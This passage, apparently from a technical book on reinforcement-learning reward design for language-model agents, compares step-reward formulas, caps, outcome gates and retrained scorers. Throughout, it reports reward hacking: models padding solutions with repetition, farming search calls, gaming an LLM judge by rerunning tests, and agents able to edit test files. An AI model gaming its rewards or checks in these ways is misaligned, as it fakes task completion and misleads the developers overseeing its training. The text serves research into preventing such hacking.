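With known answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems, the researchers could train for 500 steps without a collapse. A thank-you note earns nothing on those 800 problems, and the model evidently did not learn to treat the other 7,200 differently.

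Training can fail even when the correct answers are known. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores for Qwen2.5-7B, the run collapsed at step 365. Until step 360, only wrong solutions had been long and repetitive, which did no harm. At step 361, some very repetitive solutions ended with the right answer and earned the full reward for correctness. Within five updates, the model was repeating itself until it reached the length limit.

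The researchers tried to stop this by giving repetitive solutions no credit for correct answers. Their program detected passages repeated word for word, so the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms. They conclude that repetitive solutions with correct answers caused the collapse. The timing fits, but because the remedy failed, nobody has confirmed this by removing the suspected cause. If they are right, changing how step scores are combined would not have been enough, because the reward for the final answer was reinforcing the repetition.

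### One padded solution under four formulas

Suppose a model writes a solution with three real steps, each scored at 0.95, and then adds a hundred padding steps. In the middle column below, the PRM gives each padding step a low score of 0.15. In the last column, the padding steps are copies of a good step and also score 0.95 each. The figures leave out the reward for a right answer.

| Formula | Three real steps | With 100 steps scored 0.15 | With 100 steps scored 0.95 |
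|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.85 | 17.85 | 97.85 |
| Clip, threshold 0.5 | 0 | −35 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The sum rewards both kinds of padding, while the three alternatives reward neither. They differ in how they treat padding that the PRM scores as poor. Clip lowers the total with each poor step. The minimum lowers it only for the first, so another ninety-nine like it make no difference. Delta leaves the total unchanged, though each padding step gets far less credit than a real step would have in its place.

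When the PRM overrates the padding, none of the alternatives discourages it. The hundred copies don't lower the reward, so the step scores won't correct a model that starts repeating itself for some other reason. The model that wrote "Understand pattern" for a score of 0.98 was in roughly this position. None of the three formulas would have rewarded it for going on for 140 steps, or for writing a step with some mathematics in it instead.

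The transformed scores in PURE are also less strict than the true minimum. If a solution has three steps scored 0.95, 0.5 and 0.95, the transform with T at 0.1 gives a total of 0.51. Adding a hundred steps scored at 0.95 raises the total to 0.74, because their small weights add up to more than the weak step's large weight. The total still can't exceed the highest step score, but training can still reward a model for padding a solution that has one weak step.

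*Cliff* (2026), a method that gives a failed solution partial credit up to its first mistake, describes the general problem in terms of credit per token. If each token before the mistake earns positive credit, lengthening the correct opening of a failed solution raises its reward. Preventing this requires zero or negative credit, and the main experiments set the partial credit to zero. But *Cliff* points out that a longer opening is a fault only when the added text is padding. The reward should encourage real reasoning that takes the solution further. The formula treats both kinds of added text the same way, so only the judge can distinguish them.

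### Solutions in mathematics and actions with tools

Gao et al. and Cheng et al. worked with written solutions to math problems. Neither group trained an agent that uses tools, and the argument for each formula changes when the steps are searches, edits or commands.

Limiting the total reward is not enough for such agents. The chemistry agent's recall reward also had an upper limit, and the agent still made far too many calls. Clip and the minimum avoid that because a poor step lowers the total or at best leaves it unchanged. Fixed caps on tool bonuses, which agent developers use more often, limit the reward from repetition but don't make any step risky.

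Scoring an attempt by its lowest step reward suits a proof better than an investigation. Suppose an agent looks for the cause of a software fault. Its first guess is wrong and scores 0.2, its next four steps score 0.9 each, and it finds the fault. The attempt scores 0.2, the same as if the agent had given up after the wrong guess. Searching involves wrong guesses, and if later steps can't make up for one, the agent learns to avoid any step it is unsure of. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) reports something similar in simulated robots, where maximising the lowest reward in an attempt led to an overly conservative strategy. In a walking task, the lowest reward was typically the penalty for moving.

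In theory, Delta would handle the same attempt better. It gives the wrong guess 0.2 and three of the later steps 0.9 each, and all of them also get credit for the final success, so the agent still has an incentive to recover. The last step gets only the credit for success. But Delta needs a scorer that can judge a single action in its context. Judging an agent's action is harder than checking a line of algebra, because a search may look pointless until its result comes back.

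## The case for capping step rewards and tying them to success

Developers who train tool-using agents often add up the step rewards but limit the total. A *cap* sets a maximum on the step rewards in one attempt, so steps taken after reaching it add no reward. *Outcome gating* gives step rewards only when the final result is good. Both take a few lines of code and don't require a better scorer.

### Four rules for the search agent

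The search agent in the first example earned 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for each search. Let O be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, and let n be the number of searches. The plain reward is O + 0.1n. Capping the search reward at 0.3 gives O + min(0.1n, 0.3), gating it on a right answer gives O + O · 0.1n, and doing both gives O + O · min(0.1n, 0.3).

| Rule | Five searches, right answer | Sixteen searches, no answer | Sixteen searches, right answer |
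|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Cap of 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Outcome gate | 1.5 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Gate and cap | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

Under either rule alone, the honest attempt scores higher than the one that farms searches. But if step rewards are tied to success and not capped, an agent that searches sixteen times and then answers still earns 2.6, so padding is still rewarded in successful attempts. With both rules, the agent gains nothing from searches beyond the third, whether or not it finds the answer.

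Because GRPO compares attempts within a group, the effect of a cap or gate depends on which attempts succeed. In the earlier group with 2, 4, 8 and 16 searches, if only the four-search attempt succeeds, either the cap or the gate raises its advantage from 0.7 to 1.7 and makes the other three negative. If all four succeed, the gate has no effect, and the sixteen-search attempt keeps its advantage of 1.6. With the cap, the four successes earn 1.2, 1.3, 1.3 and 1.3, which gives advantages of −1.7 for the shortest and 0.6 for each of the others. Training then pushes the agent strongly towards a third search, even when two were enough, but not towards any more. Shrinking the bonus and the cap together would again make no difference, because the advantages in such a group depend on the number of searches at which the bonus stops growing.

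### Training without the gate

The best-known test of a gate comes from an agent whose own job is to judge. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to read a question and two long answers, look up evidence in Wikipedia, research papers or medical literature, and pick the better answer. Its reward is

R = E + λ · T if E > 0, and 0 otherwise

where E is 1 for picking the better answer, T scores the choice of search tools, and λ is 0.5.

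They then varied the reward. With E alone, the model avoided the tools, wrote shorter responses and became noticeably less accurate. When they removed the gate and gave T regardless of the verdict, the model searched too much in both training and tests. Doubling λ with the gate in place changed average accuracy by 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. So gating the tool reward seems to have mattered more than its size.

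The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because removing it also changed how bad tool scores were treated. The ungated reward ran from −0.5 to 1.5, so a bad tool score could apparently lower the total, which never happened under the gate. Hu and colleagues also don't report how many searches any version made. The gate itself is unusually weak, since a model that picks between two answers at random passes it half the time.

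Verma reports a similar failure in a search agent with 4 billion parameters. Its reward combined a score for the answer with extra points for basing answers on retrieved evidence, searching economically and using the correct format. By about step 1,000, the training score had reached 0.50, but exact matches on test questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Doubling the length limit only delayed the failure, and a second collapse followed at step 1,416. Verma writes that the agent had learned to search a lot, but the book's table shows about one query per question at step 1,000. The agent was probably earning points for answers that looked well supported rather than for activity.

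Verma's remedy multiplies all the extra terms by a gate that opens gradually:

R = F + F · σ(F) · B

Here F is the F1 score again, this time measuring word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference, σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and B is the sum of the behaviour terms. The factor F · σ(F) is 0 when nothing matches, 0.31 at an F of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect match. This smooth gate gives a half-right answer some credit for good behaviour. GRPO uses the reward only as a number, so it doesn't need the reward to be differentiable, which is part of why Verma prefers this gate to a yes-or-no one.

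B also includes the penalties for waste, so the gate removes those along with the bonuses. An agent that searches ten times and answers wrongly receives no penalty for the searches.

Verma also trained the agent without the gate in a separate ablation. Training didn't collapse, though the agent did worse than the gated one. The missing gate alone therefore can't explain the earlier collapse, and Verma concludes that gating does more to improve the quality of training than to prevent collapse. The book gives no figures for this comparison.

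Once a gate is in place, a developer can put most of the reward on the steps. *StructReward* (2026), a method for reasoning about images, gives a right answer 0.25 and up to 0.75 more for steps that match a reference solution, plus a small bonus for consistency. A wrong answer earns at most 0.10, for its format, however many of its steps match. Without the gate, a wrong answer with matching steps could earn three times as much as a right answer with none.

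### A bonus that stops growing

The simplest combination of gate and cap comes from DeepEyes, an image model whose reward Dong and colleagues used as a baseline. The model earns one extra point if its answer is right and it called a tool at least once, and additional calls don't increase the reward.

Nong, Wen and Liu wanted many more calls than that. Their *LEXIHORIZON* (2026) trains a model with 9 billion parameters to answer hard questions with a search engine that is sensitive to wording, so that a sensible query can miss the evidence because it uses the wrong form of a name. An agent that gives up early will fail on such questions. The reward therefore includes a bonus for effort,

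bonus = min(0.005 · N, 0.15) · A

where N is the number of tool calls and A is the reward for the answer. A language model grades the answer in five steps from 0 to 1, and A is 0.9 times the grade. The bonus stops growing at 30 calls. Separate penalties apply to bad format and repeated content.

A fully correct answer earns 0.9 with no calls and 1.035 with thirty or more. An answer one grade lower earns at most 0.776, so an agent can never make up for a worse answer by searching more. A partly correct answer also earns a bonus, but only in proportion to its grade. Nong and colleagues tied the bonus to the grade because an unconditional bonus could encourage redundant searches.

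Their agent scored higher than the model it started from on all three benchmarks, for instance 59.8% against 51.1% on XBench. It is unknown how much of this gain came from the bonus, because the ablations change how much text the model can handle and how it drops old search results, but keep the same gate and cap in every version.

One of those ablations shows that capping the bonus at 30 calls did not limit the agent to 30 calls. With a rule that kept only the five most recent tool results in full, the trained agent averaged 54.9 calls in tests, compared with 29.5 without the rule. Both versions had trained with the capped bonus. Calls beyond 30 earn no bonus, but they can still help the agent find the answer. The results do not show how many of them did.

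### Useless calls in right answers

A capped bonus limits how many useless calls earn reward, but the first few still do. *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of image agents in which only about half of the correct answers came with at least one crop of the region the question asked about. In the other cases, the agents cropped something else and got the right answer from the original picture, from prior knowledge or by guessing. Such a crop earns the full bonus under a reward like DeepEyes'.

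*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tests whether a bonus causes useless calls, which an audit cannot show, by comparing training runs with the same budget. One version of the model earned reward only for right answers, while another earned an extra 0.1 when a right answer included a call to the zoom tool. The bonus made the model call the tool substantially more often, both on questions it could answer without zooming and on those it could not, but its success in correcting the second kind improved only modestly. The comparison isolates the effect of a bonus that is capped and tied to success, and that effect was mostly more calls. It did not include a bonus given regardless of success, so it can't show how much worse that would have been.

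Designers have responded by making the condition stricter. FaithEyes multiplies the tool reward by the share of calls that ran correctly and produced a helpful image. The model itself judges helpfulness under a separate prompt. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) goes back to the moment before a call and rewards the call only if tests show that the agent needed to look and that it used what it saw. These conditions deal with decorative calls, but they lose the main advantage of a cap and a gate, which is that a program can apply them by counting.

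### Charging for searches, but only in right answers

A gate can also control whether a penalty applies. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) began with search agents rewarded only for the answer. By step 50, almost every attempt included a search. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence kept rising, reaching about half.

They first tried a fixed penalty on searches. The agent then avoided searches it needed, became less accurate than the agent without a penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. They attribute this to a uniform penalty treating a lazy guess the same as a disciplined decision not to search. The right number of searches also changes as the model learns. Between steps 100 and 300, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3%.

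SAAS therefore estimates during training how much searching each question needs. The model makes eight attempts, four with the search tool and four without.

- If at least two of the attempts without search are right, the question needs no search, and each search costs 0.05.
- If none of them is right but an attempt with search is, only searches beyond the smallest number that led to a right answer cost 0.05 each.
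- In all other cases, searches are free.

The penalty for extra searches applies only to fully correct answers. If a question needs searching and three attempts answer it correctly after 2, 3 and 5 searches, they receive 1.00, 0.95 and 0.85. A fourth attempt that searches five times and fails receives 0 for its answer but no penalty for its searches. The chemistry agent's precision term also penalized extra calls, but it needed a list of the right calls. SAAS instead compares each attempt with the best one in the group.

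Because failed attempts incur no penalty, an agent that rarely succeeds can't improve its reward by giving up sooner. This avoids the problem Li and Shi found with using penalties alone. But because the penalty applies only to perfect answers, a perfect answer with five unnecessary searches earns 0.75, while an answer that overlaps 80% with the reference earns 0.80.

The penalty also begins only when the agent's accuracy on held-out questions stops improving. Until then, in the first stage of training, the agent earns reward only for its answers.

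| Model | Accuracy, answer reward only | Searches per question | Accuracy, SAAS | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% | 2.26 | 45.8% | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 2.94 | 48.7% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% | 2.21 | 52.8% | 1.25 |

Averaged over seven question sets, searches fell by 43% to 67% and accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points. For the 7B model, the accuracy loss was mostly on questions that require several pieces of evidence. Accuracy stayed level on TriviaQA, a set of mostly simple factual questions, but dropped from 57.6% to 53.6% on HotpotQA and from 49.2% to 45.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The penalty evidently still suppressed some searches that the agent needed. One reason may be that the standard comes from only four attempts. If one of them guesses correctly after a single search, every other success in the group is penalized for its second and third searches,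 even if those searches made the answer reliable.

Tang and colleagues tested two parts of the design on the 3B model. Skipping the first stage and penalizing searches from the start lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%. Deciding once, before training, which questions need a search lowered it to 42.8%. Both results support their reply to the objection that penalties suppress useful searches, which is to wait until the agent can search well and then keep updating the standard. Neither experiment extended the penalty to wrong answers, so the effect of limiting it to correct ones remains unmeasured. The failed run with the fixed penalty differed in too many other ways to isolate that effect.

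The second result also matters for caps, because a developer has to choose the cap on the search bonus in advance, and no single number suits every question or every stage of training. With a cap of three searches, the agent gets no bonus for the eighth search on a hard question, but it is rewarded for two useless searches on a question that needs only one. None of these projects compares capped and uncapped bonuses with everything else held fixed, so there is little evidence for any particular number.

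### When every attempt fails

*HaPRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search within images, multiplies a right-or-wrong score by a judge's score for how well the agent gathered evidence. The judge reads only the successful attempts, which saves computation, and its scores let training distinguish between attempts when a whole group succeeds. The gate has a drawback, which its designers acknowledge. If every attempt fails, every reward is zero, which brings back the problem that step rewards were meant to solve.

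Verma also warns that the gate cures reward hacking but does not help an agent that hardly ever succeeds. The suggested remedies are to train the agent on worked examples first, to begin with easier tasks, or to give partial credit for the answer. All of these make the agent succeed more often before the gate matters. They should work well for an agent that solves one task in ten, but they offer much less for one that hardly ever succeeds, like the very small model in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

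Singh, Singh and Moturi (2025), in *Fathom-DeepResearch*, take another route and pay failed attempts, within limits. Their agent has 4 billion parameters and two tools, one for searching the web and one for reading a page. They report that training on the final answer alone eventually makes such agents repeat identical calls while accuracy gets worse. In their reward, GPT-4.1 labels every call as new or redundant. Leaving out 0.1 for correct format, the agent earns

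- for a right answer, max(1 − ρ, 0.5), where ρ is the share of its calls that were redundant
- for a wrong answer, 0.2 · min(1, S/8) + 0.2 · min(1, Q/16), where S is the number of new searches minus redundant ones, and Q is the same difference for page readings

With the format reward, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.5, and a right answer always earns at least 0.5. A failed attempt therefore never earns more than a successful one in the same group, but failed attempts can still earn different rewards. Sixteen near-identical searches score −0.35 when only the first counts as new. Sixteen different searches score 0.2, the same as eight different searches.

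In the group of four failures with 2, 4, 8 and 16 searches, all different, the scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20. Plain GRPO turns these into advantages of −1.3, −0.6, 1.0 and 1.0. Training still favours more searches, but only up to eight, and it gives no credit for repeated ones. However, a new search isn't necessarily useful. An agent can run eight different searches that have nothing to do with the task, and the formula will reward them unless the labelling model rejects them.

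The rule for right answers also has a loophole. Because ρ is the share of calls that are redundant, the agent can lower it by adding calls that count as new. If two of its four calls were redundant, it earns 0.5. If it then makes four more such calls that count as new, the share falls to a quarter and it earns 0.75 for the same answer. This gives the agent a mild incentive to pad a successful attempt with searches that look new.

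Compared with a reward for the answer and format alone, the new reward raised accuracy on four search benchmarks by 0.9 to 6.8 points. The average length of an attempt also rose from 5,500 to 14,500 tokens. The experiment replaced the whole reward at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the credit for failed attempts, the cap or the penalty for redundant calls. Some of the gain may come from longer searches. But the designers wanted longer searches, and they present the limits of 8 and 16 as settings that a developer can raise or lower to lengthen or shorten them. That is a fair answer to the objection that a cap must be chosen in advance, if the developer knows roughly how much work the tasks require.

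The same project has a second remedy for failed groups that doesn't change the reward. The training program stores the latest successful attempt at each question. When all new attempts at that question fail, the program replaces one of them with the stored success. This works only for questions the agent has solved at least once. Singh and colleagues also found that the method keeps the agent close to its older, shorter attempts and limits how far it learns to extend its search.

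### Reducing credit after the comparison

All these designs change the reward before GRPO compares the attempts. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory on a model for scientific work, applies its correction afterwards. The model trains on coding, terminal and general office-style tasks, and a program scores each finished attempt. GRPO's usual comparison gives the attempt an advantage A. A separate check then looks for definite errors in individual steps, such as a malformed message, a tool name that does not exist, or a repeated or failed call. Each step k gets a weight w between −1 and 1, and its advantage becomes

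w · A if A is positive, and A otherwise

If one attempt in a group of four succeeds, it gets an advantage of 1.7. A sound step in that attempt has a weight of 1 and keeps the full 1.7. A repeated call with a weight of 0 gets no credit, and a step with a weight of −0.5 gets −0.9, so training discourages it even though the attempt succeeded. The steps of the three failed attempts keep their negative advantages.

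No step can earn more than its attempt earned, so an agent has nothing to farm. Applying a weight after GRPO divides by the standard deviation also helps, because the division can magnify a small penalty in the reward, while a weight applied afterwards keeps the size the developer gave it.

The rule has no effect when all attempts in a group get the same result, since every advantage is then zero. It therefore doesn't discourage waste on tasks that the agent always solves, which is where SAAS has most of its effect. It also relies on errors that a program can identify with certainty, so a well-formed but pointless search keeps its full credit. The report shows rewards rising or recovering during training on several kinds of task, but it doesn't include a run without the weights.

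### The final check

Every gate relies on a checker to decide whether the attempt succeeded. *VeriGate* describes outcome rewards as hard to hack when the checker is trustworthy, and the same condition applies to gated step rewards. Gated step rewards also increase the reward for a wrong answer that the checker accepts. If the search agent makes sixteen searches and gets a wrong answer past the checker, it earns 1 under a pure outcome reward, 1.3 with a gate and a cap, and 2.6 with a gate alone. A rare mistake by the checker then gives the most heavily padded attempt the highest advantage in its group.

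Comparing the answer with a reference is usually reliable enough for short factual questions. LexiHorizon uses a language model as the grader and prompts it to treat the agent's answer as untrusted text and ignore any instructions in it. This guards against answers that contain a request for full marks, but not against wrong answers that sound right.

Coding agents have more ways to reach the checker because they work in the same files as the tests. The Intern-S2 developers keep the reference fixes and hidden tests out of the agent's workspace and reduce the project's history to a single entry, so the agent can't look up the fix. After the agent stops, the grading program restores the original test files, undoing any edits the agent made. The agent's code has to pass the tests for the fix and for existing features. The developers also record crashes of the grading program separately from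 failed solutions, so that a broken test environment doesn't count as a success for the agent.

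## The case for a better or regularly retrained judge of steps

A cap or a gate limits the reward an agent can get from a bad step score, but doesn't correct the score. Other researchers want to fix the scorer. They think an agent that gets reward for useless steps has found steps the scorer overrates, so the developer should train a more accurate scorer or keep retraining it while the agent learns.

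### How training exposes a fixed scorer

A PRM learns from a fixed collection of attempts and may score similar steps quite accurately. Training the policy on the PRM's scores then makes high-scoring steps more common, including steps that score high only because the PRM is wrong about them. Suppose a PRM gives 0.95 to a useless kind of step that makes up one in 500 steps in its training data, while sound steps average 0.8. The error barely affects the PRM's accuracy on that data, but the policy earns more reward by writing such steps more often. After enough training, most of the steps the PRM scores are of the kind it gets wrong.

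*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why training against a scorer that never changes eventually leads to reward hacking. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) gives a second cause, that the scorer learned from too few attempts to begin with.

### A household agent whose score rose as it got worse

Choudhury's experiment is one of the clearest demonstrations with an agent. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters played ALFWorld, the text simulation of household tasks, with up to 30 commands per task. The method is called AgentPRM, as is a different method by Xi and colleagues, *AgentPRM* (2025).

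Training runs in rounds. In each round, the current policy makes about 10,000 new attempts, and a program groups them by situation and action. If the policy opened the same cabinet in the same situation in five attempts, and three of those attempts succeeded, that action gets a label of about 0.6. A PRM learns to predict these labels. The policy then trains on the PRM's scores alone, with a penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy.

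In one run, Choudhury kept training against a PRM built from 10,000 attempts. After 400 steps, the agent's success rate began to fall, dropping from 82% to 70%, while the score the PRM gave it on validation tasks kept rising. The method compares alternative actions at a single point in the task and does not add up their scores, so longer attempts did not automatically score higher. The agent must have been choosing actions that the PRM overrated, though the paper does not describe them.

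Choudhury also tried to detect the problem without measuring success, by training several PRMs on different parts of the data. If the PRMs made different mistakes, their scores should begin to diverge once the policy exploited one of them. Instead, all the scores rose together. The PRMs evidently shared the error, perhaps because their data came from the same policy playing the same games. Measuring the success rate is hard at scale, and Choudhury leaves open how to detect the problem reliably without it.

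Retraining the PRM helped. Success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% before training to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% after successive rounds. Progress levelled off within each round, which Choudhury attributes to the policy exploiting the current PRM. A PRM trained on newer attempts then allowed further gains. The average number of actions fell from 14.9 to 12.7, so the agent was not padding.

A better scorer also helped within a single round. With labels from only 10,000 attempts, one run dropped from 64% success to 32% before it recovered. Choudhury then mixed each label equally with an estimate of how much better the action was than what a reference agent usually did, based on 70,000 of that agent's attempts. The mixed labels made training much steadier and raised success to 82%, compared with 65% for the reference agent.

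### Retraining the scorer at every step

Choudhury retrained the PRM between rounds, hundreds of training steps apart. Retraining it continuously would need new step labels for every batch of attempts. According to Cui and colleagues, estimating such labels by sampling continuations takes about ten times as many attempts as scoring whole answers. Their method, PRIME, needs no step labels.

It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which showed that a suitably designed model can learn to score steps from final results alone. The scorer is itself a language model, and a frozen reference model stands beside it. The score of each token compares the probabilities that the two models give it:

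score of token t = β · log(probability under the scorer / probability under the reference)

An answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Training raises this sum for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones, which makes the scorer more likely than the reference to produce the tokens found in right answers. With β at 0.05, as in PRIME, a token earns 0.035 if the scorer gives it twice the probability that the reference does, and loses 0.035 if the scorer gives it half.

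At the start, the scorer and the reference are both copies of the policy, so every token scores zero. Each training step then goes as follows.

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 problems, and a program checks them.
2. The training program drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
3. The scorer gives every token in the remaining answers a score.
4. The scorer trains on the same answers, using only the program's verdicts.
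5. The policy trains on the token scores and the verdicts together.

Cui and colleagues tested whether retraining helps, using a scorer already trained on 500,000 additional examples. When they froze the scorer, it was at first highly accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones, but its accuracy fell steadily as the policy changed. When they kept updating it, its accuracy rose, and the policy performed better than it did with the frozen scorer. A scorer that began as a plain copy of the policy did better still. They suggest that the copy suited the policy's own answers, whereas the additional examples came from other models.

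On seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, PRIME averaged 41.0% after 240 training steps, compared with 36.9% for training on final results alone. It needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward. Each step took 28% longer (680 seconds instead of 531), so PRIME reached that reward in about half the time.

This is good evidence that a frozen scorer becomes outdated and that updating it helps. It is weaker evidence about gaming, because the policy also earned reward for correct final answers in every run. PRIME also adds up token scores, which Cheng and colleagues blame for padding, and its gains over outcome rewards persisted through 800 training steps.

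*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that this type of scorer may generalise worse to unfamiliar text than a model with an explicit score output, possibly because it relies more on superficial features of individual tokens. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), which trains models for conversations, repeats the concern. Constant retraining reduces the problem by keeping the scorer's training data close to what the policy writes, but the scorer then depends on being retrained.

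### From tokens to an agent's actions

An agent's attempt can run to many thousands of tokens. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, argue that scoring each token adds too much noise at that length. Their method, iStar, gives one score to each whole action, including the reasoning that precedes it. The scorer learns from pairs of better and worse attempts at the same task, and its reference model is the most recent version of the policy instead of the original model. The agent then receives one advantage for the result of its attempt and another for each action, based on how that action's score compares with those of all other actions in the group.

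In WebShop, the simulated online shop, the agent completed 86.5% of tasks. It completed 77.4% when Liu and colleagues trained it with the same algorithm on final results alone, and 81.5% with PRIME. In a visual puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, it reached 91.7%, compared with 86.3%. These are averages over three runs, and the WebShop gain over training on final results alone is much larger than the variation between runs.

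When every attempt at a task fails, the scorer learns nothing new from them because it has no successful attempt to compare with the failed ones. It still scores the actions, using what it learned from other tasks. The agent depends most on the scorer in these cases, even though the scorer has no recent evidence about the task.

### Checklists that change with the agent

A checklist can also go out of date. An item that checks whether the agent searched is useful while the agent tends to guess, but it stops distinguishing good attempts from bad once the agent always searches. The remaining mistakes are searches for the wrong person or repeated searches. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *ARCO* to argue that both the checklist and the model that applies it should change during training.

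The scorer is a small open model that writes three criteria for each action and scores the action from −1 to 1 on each. The average is the step reward. After each batch, the scorer is trained to make the step rewards in an attempt add up to the final result, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it fits perfectly, an attempt with sixteen searches and no answer gets a total reward of 0, and one with five searches and a right answer gets 1. Padding can then increase the total reward only where the scorer's fit is wrong.

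The scorer could also satisfy this rule by writing meaningless criteria that produce convenient numbers. To prevent this, Tian and colleagues penalize it for moving away from the style of criteria it learned from a stronger model's examples before this training. The penalty keeps the wording readable but does not guarantee the scores are right.

The agents answered questions that require several searches, drawn from three test sets of 500. With each of two base models, ARCO had the highest accuracy on every set, beating the next best method by 0.8 to 2.8 points, or only 4 to 14 questions. It beat the method of Xi and colleagues, which uses a frozen PRM, by 1.6 to 10.0 points. But the two scorers differ in many other ways, and none of ARCO's ablations freezes its scorer, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from retraining.

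Tian and colleagues' comparison includes the reward from DR Tulu, a 2025 project on training research agents. This reward revises a pool of checklist items in response to the policy's recent attempts, but the language model that applies them stays frozen and scores only the whole attempt. It did worse than a checklist written before training in all six cases, for example 32.2% against 38.0% on HotpotQA with the larger base model, so revising the checklist alone evidently did not help there. The test is unfair to DR Tulu, however, because its designers built the reward for long research answers, and these questions have short answers that a program can check.

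ARCO's scores are much less useful for spotting wasted searches, the actions that most need judging, than for spotting bad answers. Tian and colleagues checked how often an action from a successful attempt scored higher than one from a failed attempt. This happened 82% to 87% of the time for final answers and 58% to 65% of the time for searches, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They attribute the difference to the training rule, which fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the steps.

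### Tying each step to the steps before it

Conditional Reward Modeling takes the other route and builds a better scorer once, before the policy begins to train. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, object that most PRMs score a step without a clear link to earlier steps or to the final answer. Their scorer estimates h_t, the probability that step t is the one where the solution goes wrong, given that every earlier step was sound. The chance that a solution of T steps is still right at the end is then

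S = (1 − h₁) · (1 − h₂) · … · (1 − h_T)

and the reward for each step is r_t = log(1 − h_t). Added together, these rewards give log S. This is a form of potential-based shaping in which the potential is the logarithm of the chance that the solution is still right.

A probability cannot be negative, so no step can earn more than zero. If three steps each have a 5% chance of being the first mistake, S is 0.86 and the total reward is −0.15. Adding a hundred padding steps with a 1% chance each would lower S to 0.31 and the total to −1.16. If the scorer assigns each padding step a 0% chance, the total stays at −0.15.

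Clip has the same property, and a model trained with it may earn the most reward by writing very little. Conditional Reward Modeling counters this by also training the scorer on whether whole solutions reached the right answer, so an unfinished solution should get a low S. But the scorer can learn to give unfinished solutions a low S only if its training data contains similar failures.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards. The table gives the average over six mathematics benchmarks.

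| Reward | Final answers checked? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | No | 36.9% |
| PURE (minimum step score) | No | 42.2% |
| Conditional Reward Modeling | No | 48.5% |
| Right answers only | Yes | 43.7% |
| PRIME | Yes | 44.5% |
| PURE with right answers | Yes | 46.7% |
| Conditional Reward Modeling with right answers | Yes | 49.7% |

With an ordinary process reward model (PRM), the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the answers became long and almost entirely repetitive. This did not happen with Conditional Reward Modeling, even though the model being trained had no access to correct answers. Conditional Reward Modeling also did better than rewarding only correct final answers. However, three of the six benchmarks are competitions with 30 or 40 problems each, and without them its lead shrinks from 4.9 points to 1.4.

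The results show that a frozen scorer can remain usable throughout a training run, but they do not show that better judgement is the reason. The method also changed the reward calculation so that rewards never exceed zero, which would have kept agents from gaining by repetition even with a much worse scorer.

Step labels made the scorer much more accurate. When it had to pick the best of 128 solutions, it was right 56.6% of the time if its training data marked the first mistake in every wrong solution, 47.6% if it was trained on a tenth of that data, and 38.2% with no such marks. By contrast, *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that extra step labels from the same dataset did not improve its scorer, so a developer can do without them when using that design but not the first one.

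### Stage rewards for coding agents

*Lean4AgenticRL* applies the idea of a better judge to long coding and terminal tasks and documents an agent gaming that judge. The agent first explores the project and writes a plan with stages such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and checking the fix. A large language model translates the plan into Lean 4, a language for programs and mathematical proofs, and writes the conditions that must hold when each stage ends. After the attempt, a language model assigns each of the agent's steps to a stage.

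The agent then receives rewards at three levels. The outcome reward α is 1 if the finished work passes its tests and −1 if it fails. The stage reward β is 1 if the stage's conditions are met when the stage ends and −1 otherwise. Programs check some of these conditions, and an LLM judge assesses those that require interpretation.

The judge creates a loophole. A condition may require the agent to have tried several fixes and tested each one. An agent can run the same test command several times without changing anything, and the judge may accept this as diligent work. The third reward, γ, is meant to close the loophole. It is −1 for a step that breaks one of six rules and 0 otherwise, so the agent can't earn anything from it. Programs apply the rules, which penalize

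- running the same command for a third time in a row
- commands that do nothing, such as a pause
- commands that only print fixed text
- scripts that only print fixed text
- steps before the last one that contain no action
- repeating a command within a stage when nothing has changed since.

A step's reward is the outcome plus half the stage reward in successful attempts, or a fifth of it in failed ones. A step that breaks a rule gets a reward of at most −1.

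| Step | Stage passed | Stage failed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempt, no rule broken | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Successful attempt, rule broken | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Failed attempt, no rule broken | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Failed attempt, rule broken | −1.0 | −1.2 |

The limit of 0.5 ensures that an ordinary step in a successful attempt earns more than any step in a failed one. These rewards do not accumulate over an attempt, because the method compares each step with other steps from the same stage. An agent that reruns a test therefore gains only if the judge then passes the stage.

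### With and without the penalties

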